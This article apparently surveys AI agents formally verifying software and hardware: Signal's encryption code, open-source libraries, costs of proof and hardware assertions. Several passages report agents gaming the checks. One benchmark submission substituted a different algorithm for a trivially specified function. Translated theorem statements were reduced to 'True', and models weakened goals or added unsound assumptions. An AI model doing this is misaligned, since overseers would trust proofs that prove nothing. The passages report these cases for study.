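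An agent can also exploit the benchmark itself. During Vero's development, one submission for a shortest-path problem defined its function as whatever answer the specification describes, which made the proof trivial. It then had Lean's compiler run an ordinary algorithm in place of that function. The algorithm gave the right answers on more than 20,000 test cases, but the proof did not cover that algorithm. The theorem used no suspicious axiom, so the usual audit would not have caught the substitution. Vero now rejects the Lean feature that makes it possible.

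Models may also have seen the answers in their training data. Iris has been public for years, and although Aria's longer proofs differ from the published ones, a model could have learned the main idea and written it differently. The Vero paper argues that its benchmark is largely safe because nobody had published Lean proofs for its projects. But the 13 projects that came from Dafny, Verus or Coq already had proofs in those languages. If GPT-5.5 had relied heavily on remembering those proofs, it should have done especially well on these projects. It finished seven of the 13 in code-and-proof mode, against 20 of the 30 from Python. The 13 are larger on average, so this is only weak evidence against leakage. Vero is now public, so the risk will be greater for models trained after its release.

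Vero contains no concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once and a proof must cover every possible order of their steps. The lemmas about Iris and Rust's locks show that an agent can write proofs about concurrency when experts have supplied the program and the statements, but not that it can design a concurrent program and find the invariants itself. Every project in Vero also starts from scratch, but developers spend much of their time changing existing software, and each change can break proofs that used to work.

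## Deployed software that AI agents have verified

Vero consists entirely of Lean projects. Most of the software people depend on is older, is written in other languages, and was not designed to be verified. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had proved theorems about such software. Google DeepMind worked on the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, and Anthropic worked on 123 open-source libraries.

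### Signal's encryption code

The Signal protocol encrypts each message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Signal, WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Google Messages all use it, and its reference implementation is a library called libsignal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about this library as compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design that most phones use. AlphaProof Code is also DeepMind's name for the system of agents that wrote the proofs.

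The proofs concern two parts of the protocol, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH is the handshake that starts a conversation. It lets two people agree on a secret even if one is offline, because users leave some public keys on a server in advance. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the encryption keys as the conversation goes on.

In a simplified ratchet, the phone computes each key from the one before with a function f that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so k₂ = f(k₁), k₃ = f(k₂) and so on, and it deletes each key after use. A thief who steals k₅ can compute k₆ and k₇ but not k₄, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. From time to time, the two phones also agree on a fresh random value and mix it into the next key. If they do this after k₇, the thief cannot compute k₈ without that value, a property called post-compromise security.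 This doesn't help against a thief who still has access to the phone, a distinction that Libnanews' *Signal* attributes to Signal's own documentation.

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties. They also proved authentication (a message comes from the person it appears to come from) and the secrecy of the handshake. They used the two standard kinds of cryptographic proof. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect box. The attacker may read, block, replay and forge messages, but can open an encrypted one only with the right key, and the proof shows that no sequence of such moves reveals the secret. A computational proof allows the attacker to be any program with a limited running time. Its conclusion typically has this form:

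> P(attacker breaks the protocol) ≤ c₁ · P(attacker breaks building block 1) + c₂ · P(attacker breaks building block 2) + …

The building blocks include the encryption function. The constants usually grow with the number of sessions and messages. If every building block is very hard to break, the protocol is too.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. The team also has a symbolic proof that the handshake stays secret against a future quantum computer. However, Libnanews notes that the published PQXDH specification still relies on a classical assumption for authentication, so an attacker with a quantum computer might be able to impersonate a user.

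The WPA2 theorems that KRACK sidestepped were about a design. For Signal, the agents also had to connect the design to the compiled program, instruction by instruction. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to show that the instructions behave as specified.

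### Who did what

People first set the scope and wrote instructions for several kinds of agents, including specification writers, provers and orchestrators that assign work. Agents then drafted Lean definitions of the AArch64 instructions, the registers and memory, the system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) and how Linux runs a program. Next, people and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

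After that, the provers, which ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, worked on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. Finally, agents audited the result and flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to look at again.

The work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. The summary attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of "over three million lines". This may be an earlier count, since the paper and Tom's Hardware both give the higher one.

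The team spent most of its effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as writing, "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They add that writing specifications for real code also stress-tested the research literature.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification work at Signal made the analysis faster. Four weeks is therefore not a good estimate for a library without such work.

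### Two old bugs

To test whether the specifications were too weak, the team took two bugs that Signal had fixed earlier and put them back into test copies of the program. The agents proved that each faulty copy violates one of the symbolic security theorems. Failing to find a security proof for these copies would have been only weak evidence, because the agents might have missed a proof that exists.

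This is a small version of Lahiri's completeness test, and the specifications rejected both altered programs. But the team chose both bugs, so the result shows little about kinds of faults that nobody has thought of. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

### What the Signal proofs leave out

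Because a library runs only when another program calls it, the team linked libsignal to a small command-line program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. They then verified the resulting binary, the file of machine code that the processor runs. The theorems do not cover group chats or the rest of the Signal app, so they would all remain true even if someone added code to the app that copies messages before encrypting them.

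The app on a phone also contains a different compiled copy of libsignal, and a proof about one binary does not automatically apply to another. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol but is a different program, and nobody has connected its instructions to the protocol theorems, although ETV Bharat claims in its headline that the work proved WhatsApp's encryption too.

The paper excludes key generation. If a phone's random number generator produced only a few thousand different keys, an attacker could try them all, whatever the rest of the code did.

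The proofs also take the low-level cryptography as given. Where the program calls a basic cryptographic routine, the proof relies on a contract stating what the routine does, not on the routine's instructions. A user therefore has to trust that the routine fulfils its contract and that the mathematical function it computes is hard to break. Mathematicians cannot prove with present methods that the function is hard to break, and nearly all cryptography depends on assumptions like this. Whether the routine fulfils its contract is an ordinary question about a program, which other projects have answered for other libraries.

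DeepMind's researchers told ETV Bharat's readers that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this before, by any method. In their paper, they make a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that these are the first proofs to connect protocol-level guarantees to the *unmodified* code of a widely used implementation. Researchers had previously written new implementations to verify, or verified parts of existing ones.

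### Fuzz tests as specifications

The Signal team needed experts to write its specifications. Anthropic avoided much of this work by using specifications that in a sense already existed. It worked with Theorem, which specialises in verifying programs, and announced the results in October 2026.

Many open-source libraries come with fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library, for example as if they were an image file. A tool called a fuzzer runs it again and again with random or slightly altered inputs and reports any crash. The fuzzer establishes this:

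> For each input b that the fuzzer tried: the test does not crash on b.

Claude turned such tests into specifications, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026), a news report that relies on an article in Interesting Engineering. In simplified form, a specification of this kind reads:

> For every input b that meets the stated conditions: the test does not crash on b.

Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where other programs can call into the 123 libraries, and Rocq checked the proofs. They are about machine code for RISC-V, an openly published processor design.

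The approach makes it harder for an agent to choose a convenient theorem, because the libraries' developers wrote the tests before anyone planned any proofs. Someone still has to confirm that Claude translated each test faithfully. The specifications are also modest, since a parser that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The proofs cover only about two entry points per library on average.

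Even so, the project exposed hundreds of bugs, some of which had escaped ordinary testing for years. In one decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero. Subtracting 1 from an unsigned 32-bit counter that holds 0 gives 4,294,967,295, so a program that uses such a counter to track its remaining space may then write far beyond the memory it owns. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because they have to run so many, whereas a proof has to cover large inputs too. Other bugs included an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of file operations, and a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser.

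One of the reported bugs is a logic error, rather than a crash, that let someone get around a restriction on loading files. Some fuzz tests also check results, so a few of the specifications may have required more than the absence of crashes.

Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions. People who run the old versions don't benefit until the libraries' maintainers adopt the repairs.

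The proofs apply to programs that have a single thread and are statically linked, meaning that one file contains all the library code the program needs. They also assume that the program runs on a model of Linux rather than Linux itself. Many real programs use several threads and load shared libraries when they start. Few people run the verified libraries on RISC-V, since most phones have Arm processors and most laptops have Arm or x86 ones.

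Fixing the bugs helps more people than the proofs do. A mistake in a library's source code usually ends up in the machine code for every processor, so a repair helps all the library's users, while a proof about the RISC-V binary covers only that binary. For Signal, by contrast, the agents found no new bugs, and the proofs were the only result.

### Why both teams worked on machine code

Proofs about source code usually assume that the compiler is correct. CompCert removes that assumption for C programs, but libsignal is mostly in Rust, whose standard compiler has not been proved correct. Verifying the compiled binary takes the compiler out of the trusted base, because the proof fails if the compiler introduces a fault that violates the specification. The method also works for any language that compiles to the same instructions, which is useful when there are 123 libraries to verify.

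Verifying the machine code also avoids the mistake in the absolute-value example. An Arm compiler typically turns that function into two instructions, one that compares the number with zero and one that negates it if it is negative. A correct model of the processor defines both instructions for 32-bit words, so nobody can prove the false claim that the result is never negative.

The disadvantage is that machine code lacks most of the structure that helps a person or an agent reason. It has no types, named variables or loops, only registers, memory addresses and jumps. Most of the 6.5 million lines about Signal deal with this level. A proof of this kind also applies to only one binary. If the developers change the code or compile it with a newer compiler, the instructions change and the proof needs repair.

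A just-in-time compiler, or JIT, produces machine code while a program is running, so that code does not exist when the proof is written. Web browsers use JITs to speed up JavaScript. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a complete JIT engine for a dynamic language, which AI agents built and verified in four weeks with one researcher guiding them. It is a research system, not deployed software. The proof has two layers. The first shows that a Lean model of the JIT produces safe code for every well-formed function, whatever the engine has observed about the running program. The second shows that the JIT in the actual binary writes exactly the code that the model produces. Together they give a safety theorem for all inputs. The proof is about 75 times as large as the C code, which its developers consider impractical for people but manageable for agents.

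*SafeJIT* also argues that such proofs do not make verified compilers obsolete. One reason is that Leroy's theorem covers every program that CompCert compiles, whereas a team that verifies binaries needs a new proof for each one.

Leaving the compiler out of the trusted base also means adding a model of the processor to it. If the model defines an instruction wrongly, the theorem describes a processor different from the real one. Agents drafted this model for the Signal proofs, which made the human review of it important. Engineers can test such a model by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip and comparing the results.

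Projects can also share a model. *SafeJIT* uses models written in Sail, a language for describing processor instruction sets. The more people use a shared model, the more likely someone is to notice a mistake in it. But the model still has to be translated for the proof assistant. The Ethereum Foundation supports proofs that a system called SP1 implements RISC-V instructions correctly. Its list of what readers must trust includes the Sail model, the tools that translate that model and SP1's own rules into Lean, and the theorem statements and their assumptions.

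### Proofs about source code

Other teams verify source code and assume the compiler is correct. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company does this for new algorithms in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. Microsoft turns an algorithm's published standard into a formal specification and uses a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust code into a model in Lean. It then proves that the model meets the specification. AI agents help extend the method to more algorithms. This work verifies the kind of low-level cryptography that the Signal proofs assume is correct, though in a different library and at a different level.

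Aeneas handles safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rules out most memory errors. Applying the proofs to the Rust source requires assuming that the Lean translation behaves the same way. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), which uses the same tool, the evidence for this assumption comes from differential testing, which runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. If the translation is faulty, the theorems are still true of the Lean program but might not hold for the Rust source.

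Proofs about source code are easier to keep up to date than proofs about binaries. The verification company Cryspen worked with Signal on SPQR, the part of the Triple Ratchet that protects against quantum computers. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run automatically when Signal's engineers change the code, and raise an error if a change breaks an invariant and might cause a crash. These proofs cover only the core of SPQR and prove much less than DeepMind's theorems do. But the engineers can maintain and extend them as part of their normal work, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible with millions of lines of proof about a binary.

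A more ambitious project, Signal Shot, aims to produce a machine-checked proof of Signal's whole messaging stack in Lean. The Beneficial AI Foundation is funding it, according to *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, a post by Runtime Verification, which plans to take part. DeepMind's proofs overlap with this work, and its published specifications could save the project effort. The project is not redundant, however, because much of Signal lies outside the program DeepMind verified.

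Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore formalised Move's borrow checker in Lean and proved it correct with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Move is a programming language for smart contracts, which are programs that control assets on a blockchain. Its borrow checker rejects programs that use references unsafely, for example by keeping a reference to a coin after moving the coin to another account, then using the reference as if the coin were still there.

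The result is 39,000 lines of metatheory, meaning theorems about a language and its rules rather than about one program. Such a proof covers every program that the rules accept, but it applies to the checker that people run only if that checker follows the same rules.

Slides that Lean (2026) published in June report that the work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. With 21 working days in a month, that is a speedup of about four to five times. The estimate was not checked against a control group, and an expert may misjudge how long a job would have taken. Claude repaired broken proofs, applied Sergey's patterns to similar cases, and handled the routine cases in the proof that each step of a program keeps its references valid. Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies, and reasoning about calls from one function to another took two days. The models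 he used were several months older than those used for the Signal proofs.

### What outsiders have checked

Dozens of people rebuilt the Riemann proof within a day of its release. None of the reports about Signal or the 123 libraries mentions a similar effort, but DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs, so outsiders can run Lean's kernel on them. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said the work gave his organisation greater confidence in its code. He knows the code well, but his endorsement is not an independent check.

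Rerunning the kernel would also establish less for Signal than it did for the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement was short and already public. For Signal, outsiders would have to judge whether about 26,000 lines of new specifications and semantics correctly describe Signal's goals and an Arm processor. Looking at each line for one second would take a little over seven hours, and judging whether the lines are correct would take far longer.

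The bugs in the libraries are much easier to confirm, because a maintainer can run the library on the reported input and see it crash, without trusting Claude, Rocq or the model of RISC-V.

| Project | What was proved | Level | Main assumptions | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal (DeepMind) | Forward secrecy, authentication, post-compromise security, handshake secrecy | AArch64 machine code of a small program linked to libsignal | Low-level cryptography, key generation, models of the processor and Linux | Set the scope, helped write the specifications and reviewed them all, examined the flagged 1 per cent |
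| 123 libraries (Anthropic and Theorem) | No crashes at 239 entry points, under stated conditions | RISC-V machine code | Models of the processor and Linux, one thread, static linking | Wrote the original fuzz tests |
| *SafeJIT* | Safety of a JIT engine for all inputs | RISC-V and x86-64 machine code | Sail models of the processors | One researcher guided the agents |
| SymCrypt (Microsoft) | Rust code agrees with a specification drawn from a standard | Rust source, through a Lean model | Aeneas's translation, the Rust compiler | Worked on code and proofs with help from agents |
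| Move borrow checker (Sergey) | The checker's rules exclude unsafe references | Mathematical model of the language | The checker in use follows the model | Devised the new proof strategies |

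## What verification costs and how it scales

DeepMind's agents took four weeks to produce their proofs about Signal. Similar proofs have historically taken expert teams years, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. Expert labour used to be most of the cost. Agents now do much of that labour, but someone still has to pay for their computing, keep the proofs working as software changes, and review what the agents have proved.

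### How effort grew before AI

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from seL4 and two other large software proofs, all in Isabelle. The researchers measured the size of each lemma's statement by counting the different definitions it relies on, and compared this with the length of its proof. In every project they found roughly the same relationship:

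> lines of proof ≈ c × (size of statement)²

Doubling the size of a statement therefore makes its proof about four times as long. If a statement with 50 definitions needs 100 lines of proof, one with 100 definitions needs about 400, and one with 500 needs about 10,000.

The same group had found that labour grows in proportion to the length of a proof, and that seL4's code grows in proportion to its specification. Together, these results suggest that a kernel twice as large would take about four times as much work to verify. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) treats this as an indication, not yet a way to predict costs, because the three studies measured different things and c varied widely between projects. The quadratic relationship between statement size and proof length is also much weaker when the count includes definitions that appear in a statement but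 not in its proof. A later study of Isabelle's public archive found the pattern in only about 50 of 200 entries, although software proofs fitted it best.

If proofs do grow this way, comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code is misleading, as microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) points out. The ratio would rise with program size, so a low ratio may only mean that the program was small.

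The formula also suggests why dividing a proof helps. If a statement splits into two independent halves, each half needs a proof a quarter the size of the original, so the two proofs together are half its size. Splitting a real system saves less because its parts share definitions.

### Two fleets in mathematics

Some theorems are short but extremely hard to prove. Klein and colleagues' example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first correct proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, is 129 pages long. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard began leading a project to write a proof in Lean, and mathematicians expected the work to take years.

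In 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof that dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems along the way and used 29,500 of them. They produced about 6 billion output tokens, or about 460 per line of proof. A line of Lean contains far fewer tokens than that, but the total also includes the agents' reasoning and failed attempts.

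The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Only about 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts. The project succeeded after it moved to a platform called Prove2Me. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, had designed the platform with colleagues at Columbia University.

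The start-up Axiom Math used a fleet of AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that about 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. Axiom gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find their own tasks within it.

### How the agents avoid repeating each other's work

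*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that coordinates agents by storing theorem statements separately from their proofs. Nobody can change a statement once it is published, and an agent may use a statement in a proof before anyone has proved it.

Suppose an agent proves theorem T from two unproved lemmas, L₁ and L₂. The platform lists both lemmas as open tasks. Two other agents can work on them without reading the proof of T, and T counts as proved once both lemmas are proved. The links between statements form a graph with no loops, so no theorem can depend on itself. Agents use the graph to choose their next task.

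To avoid duplicates, agents search plain-language descriptions of existing statements before they add a new one. The project lead also chooses an official formal version of each important lemma, because different agents might otherwise formalise it in incompatible ways and be unable to use each other's results.

Agents can also disprove statements. In one project, an agent based a proof on a lemma, and another agent showed that the lemma was false because it lacked a boundary condition. The first agent then published a corrected lemma, which completed that part of the proof.

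Chen and colleagues compare their projects with an earlier one in which about 30,000 agents formalised a combinatorics textbook in a week, writing 130,000 lines and using an estimated $100,000 of computing. On Chen and colleagues' platform, Prove2Me, six agents wrote 151,000 lines formalising another textbook in 13 days, using two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400 in total. Subscription prices may be far below the cost of the computing, and the Prove2Me project also had newer models. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that their platform accounts for the difference.

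### From mathematics to software

In both large mathematical projects, the agents had human texts to follow. Claude worked from a published simplification of Wiles's proof, and Axiom's agents translated a reference work. An agent that verifies new software usually has no written proof and must find the invariants itself. Yao and colleagues also point out that each program introduces its own definitions, so fewer existing lemmas apply than for a mathematical theorem, which mostly uses definitions from an existing library. A program's specification, unlike Fermat's theorem, may also change with every release.

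*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed a fleet of agents that ported the core of CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The Lean version has 391,963 lines. These agents also had a human proof to follow, so the project tested their coordination more than their ability to find new arguments.

The fleet divided the compiler into 166 units and translated the definitions and theorem statements before most of the proofs. Other agents then compared the translations with the originals. The files had compiled without errors, but the first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that the translation had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. Because the audit came early, the fleet could repair the statements before thousands of proofs depended on them. Review and repair used about 59 per cent of the recorded tokens.

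The agents did nearly all the technical work. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with them, only three gave technical direction, and nearly 89 per cent dealt with workflow and coordination. When the expert stopped the automatic stage, 471 of the 4,908 recorded proof obligations remained, and the agents completed them in sessions that the expert guided.

The Signal project is better evidence that fleets of agents can verify software when they have no complete proof to copy, although the agents there had no original to check the specifications against.

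### What a verified line costs

The clearest cost figure comes from Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) estimate that verification from scratch costs "a few dollars per line" of Rust. At an illustrative $3 per line, their 16,700 lines would cost about $50,000. The estimate appears to cover the AI models but not people's time. For comparison, seL4 took 20 person-years, which would come to more than $500 per verified line of C if a person-year cost $200,000. However, seL4 is a kernel, which is a different kind of program, and its 20 person-years included building tools.

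Verifying one part of a SymCrypt algorithm initially took about six months. An agent now takes about a week to specify, write and verify another algorithm, and people spend a few days reviewing it. Ho and colleagues don't calculate a speedup from this, because their tools and the AI models both improved during the project. On seven hard proofs, Opus 4.8 cost about 2.5 times as much as Claude Opus 5.

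Reusing verified code seems to save a lot of proof work. The core specifications of ML-DSA and HPKE are almost the same length, at 500 and 502 lines. ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, needed about 35,000 lines of proof. HPKE, an encryption scheme that combines algorithms the team had already verified, needed only about 6,100. ML-DSA also involves harder mathematics, so reuse probably explains only part of the difference.

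Single functions can be very cheap to verify. CoCo-Prover, Yao and colleagues' system, proved all 161 CLEVER programs correct with GPT-5.6-Terra for about $100, or 62 cents each. Whole projects cost far more, and a larger budget does not always help. With the same model, two of the competing systems solved few additional problems after spending $5 on each problem. Yao and colleagues found that these systems spent the extra money mostly on more work of the kind they had already discarded.

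For the largest projects, no total price is public:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Public information about computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | About 6 billion output tokens, no price |
| Stacks Project | About 16 million | No cost in Mehta's report |
| CompCert port | 392,000 | 83.5 billion recorded tokens, no price |
| Signal | 6.5 million | DeepMind did not disclose the cost, according to UA.News |

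Output tokens alone are not enough to estimate a price. The CompCert port produced about 735 output tokens per line, close to the figure for Fermat, but output was only 0.3 per cent of all the tokens recorded. Nearly all the rest was text that agents read, such as source code and earlier conversation. About 94 per cent of that input came from a cache, and AI companies usually charge less for cached input. Anthropic has not said how much its agents read while working on Fermat.

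### Time and memory

Checking a finished proof takes little compute. Even for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Nanoda needed only the equivalent of about 37 hours on one thread.

While agents are writing a proof, however, they run the checker repeatedly. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file makes Lean recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Earlier fleets of agents put all their changes through a single queue, which became the bottleneck. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so a new proof of a lemma does not affect the theorems that use it. Anthropic says this made compilation faster and reduced the computing resources required.

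The context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, also limits the agents. Wang's team gave each agent at most four related proofs at a time, because a larger batch might not fit. Some of the hard SymCrypt proofs needed a window of a million tokens.

Slow checking also leaves an agent less time to try ideas. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make CompCert generate faster programs, once in Lean and once in Rocq. It completed 106 fully proved versions in Lean and 40 in Rocq. Programs compiled with the selected Lean version ran in 11.7 per cent less time than those compiled with the original CompCert. The reduction was 2.3 per cent with the selected Rocq version. Build speed may not explain the difference, because there was only one run in each language and the model may be better at Lean.

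### Proofs that stop working

A proof can break even when the program has not changed. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes memory-copying code that he had proved correct in SPARK seven years earlier. The latest version of the prover could no longer prove it. Automatic provers search with heuristics, and a new version may miss a proof that the old one found.

Ochem expected the repair to take him several days. An agent completed it in about an hour with a few hints, and spent most of that time running the prover. The agent then simplified the proof so that the prover's time limit could be 120 seconds instead of 600.

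Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, so he has an interest in the result, but the repaired code is public. The case was also favourable, because he already knew that the code was correct and the reasons were written into it as assertions.

When developers change a program, a failed proof may mean that they have introduced a bug. In SymCrypt's implementation of the SHA-3 hash function, an agent could not complete one case of a proof. It found that a function could overwrite bytes it had just produced, and drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. Microsoft's engineers found the same bug independently through testing. An agent could also have finished that proof by assuming that the case never occurs. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to complete proofs by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goals, so people must review any theorem statement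 that changes during a repair.

Agents now handle much of the routine proof repair in SymCrypt as the code and tools change. But the large AI-written proofs all date from 2026, so nobody knows how much work they will take to maintain over many years. seL4's proofs grew from 200,000 to more than 600,000 lines as its developers proved further properties and supported new features and processors.

### Programs with several threads

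Two concurrent threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. A proof avoids examining each interleaving separately by using an invariant that every thread's steps preserve.

Agents have proved the Iris lemmas about concurrency, but there is little evidence of the cost of verifying a whole concurrent program. Vero contains no concurrent programs, and Aeneas, which translates SymCrypt's Rust into Lean, does not support concurrency. The prices above are therefore a poor guide to the cost of verifying concurrent software such as a database or a web server.

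### What people still have to read

Based on Libnanews's figures, the Signal proofs contain about 250 lines for every trusted line. Lean checks the proofs, but people have to review the trusted lines. At a purely illustrative rate of 100 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to review all 26,000 trusted lines.

SymCrypt suggests that review may be slower. The core specifications of its eight groups of algorithms average about 300 lines, and people spend "a few days" reviewing each new algorithm. If that means 24 working hours, they review about 13 lines an hour, and 26,000 lines would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because reviewers also examine other material, such as the theorem statements about the code.

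Some methods make review easier. Ho's team writes each specification to match the published standard line by line, so that reviewers can read the two side by side. The team also runs the specification on official test cases. On Prove2Me, an agent that has not seen the source text translates each important Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the source. The reviewer doesn't need to know Lean, but the agent can make mistakes.

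The amount of review should also grow more slowly than the proofs. In seL4, specifications grew in proportion to the code, while the length of a proof grew with the square of the statement's size. If the same pattern held for a program ten times as large as the one in the Signal project, agents would have to write about 100 times as much proof, but people would have only ten times as much to review. At 100 lines an hour, the review would still take 2,600 hours.

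## Verified chips and processor designs

A chip's circuits, unlike software, can't be changed once the chip is made. Manufacturers can sometimes work around a faulty circuit in software, but this usually makes the chip slower. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a table inside the divider lacked a few entries. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions gave a wrong result. It offered free replacements, took a charge of $475 million, and later used formal verification on the arithmetic units of new processors.

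A fault that engineers find before the first sale can also be expensive. According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million, and sending one design to the factory costs up to tens of millions. Verification, which here mostly means testing, often takes more than half the total.

Testing every pair of 32-bit operands would take centuries even at a billion pairs per second. Before manufacture, engineers mostly have to simulate the chip, which is far slower. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) ran a program on a processor design in 11 seconds using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The same program took 3.9 hours in simulation, which ran at about 100,000 clock cycles per second. At that speed, testing one pair per cycle, a simulator would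 need nearly six million years for all 2^64 pairs.

### From instruction set to layout

Designers describe a chip at several levels, and check each level in a different way:

| Level | What it describes | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The instructions available to programs, and their effects on registers and memory | Human review, test programs |
| Register-transfer level (RTL) | The chip's registers and the rules that update them at each clock tick | Properties of the design, conformance to the instruction set |
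| Gates | A network of simple logic gates and storage cells | Equivalence with the RTL |
| Layout | The shapes of transistors and wires on the silicon | Agreement with the gates, the factory's geometric rules, estimates of signal delays |

Engineers write the RTL in a language such as Verilog. Software tools then turn it into gates and arrange the gates on the chip.

The circuit that grants two devices access to a shared bus shows how these checks work. Let a and b record whether device A or device B holds the bus, and let p and q be their requests. A designer might write:

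> next a = p
>
> next b = q and not a

The property to prove is that a and b are never both on. A model checker refutes it in one step. If neither device holds the bus and both request it, a and b both turn on, because both rules use the old value of a, which is still off. A programmer could easily miss this, because the same two lines would be correct in ordinary software, which runs them in order. Krishna's team saw AI models make this kind of mistake, reasoning about Verilog as if it were sequential code. Changing the second rule to "q and not p" fixes the fault, since a and b could then both turn on only if p were on and off at once.

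The next check compares the RTL with the gates. A tool might build "q and not p" by feeding p and the opposite of q into a single NOR gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are off. An equivalence checker searches for an input on which the two versions' outputs differ. The two versions usually have the same registers, so the checker can compare the logic between registers piece by piece, without exploring long sequences of states.

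Conformance to the instruction set is harder to define, because a processor usually works on several instructions at once. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives a definition for simple processors that finish at most one instruction per clock cycle, in program order. In words:

> Each time an instruction finishes, the registers and memory are as the instruction set prescribes, and they change at no other time.

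Proving that a processor executes its instructions correctly requires a formal description of the instruction set. Arm publishes one for its processors, whereas Intel and AMD publish prose and pseudocode. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) presents a formal description of RISC-V in Rocq and a proof that one hardware arithmetic unit correctly carries out every basic integer operation on two registers.

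### Assertions written by AI models

Model checkers can prove properties with little human help, but people have to write those properties. Engineers write them as assertions, which are statements about signals over time. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), about 80 per cent of projects that use assertions write them in the SystemVerilog Assertions language.

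*FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI models could write assertions from English descriptions. It used a formal tool to check whether each model's assertions were logically equivalent to 79 written by human experts. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, wrote valid syntax in 91 per cent of cases but an equivalent assertion in only 46 per cent. One task was to state that whenever an item enters a queue, an item eventually leaves. GPT-4o omitted a keyword that requires an item to leave at some point. Without it, the assertion never fails, even for a queue that never releases anything, because an item might still leave after any finite wait.

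Newer systems run the formal tool themselves. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) describes an agent that looks up a design's signals and registers, writes assertions and sends them to JasperGold, a commercial formal tool. If JasperGold finds an error or a counterexample, the agent revises the assertion, with up to three rounds of checking. On 192 synthetic designs, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B reached a reported score of 82 per cent with the tools and 43 per cent without them. JasperGold proved 790 of the agent's assertions and refuted 260, which means it proved 75 per cent of those it decided. The reported 82 per cent may be higher because it is an average over designs.

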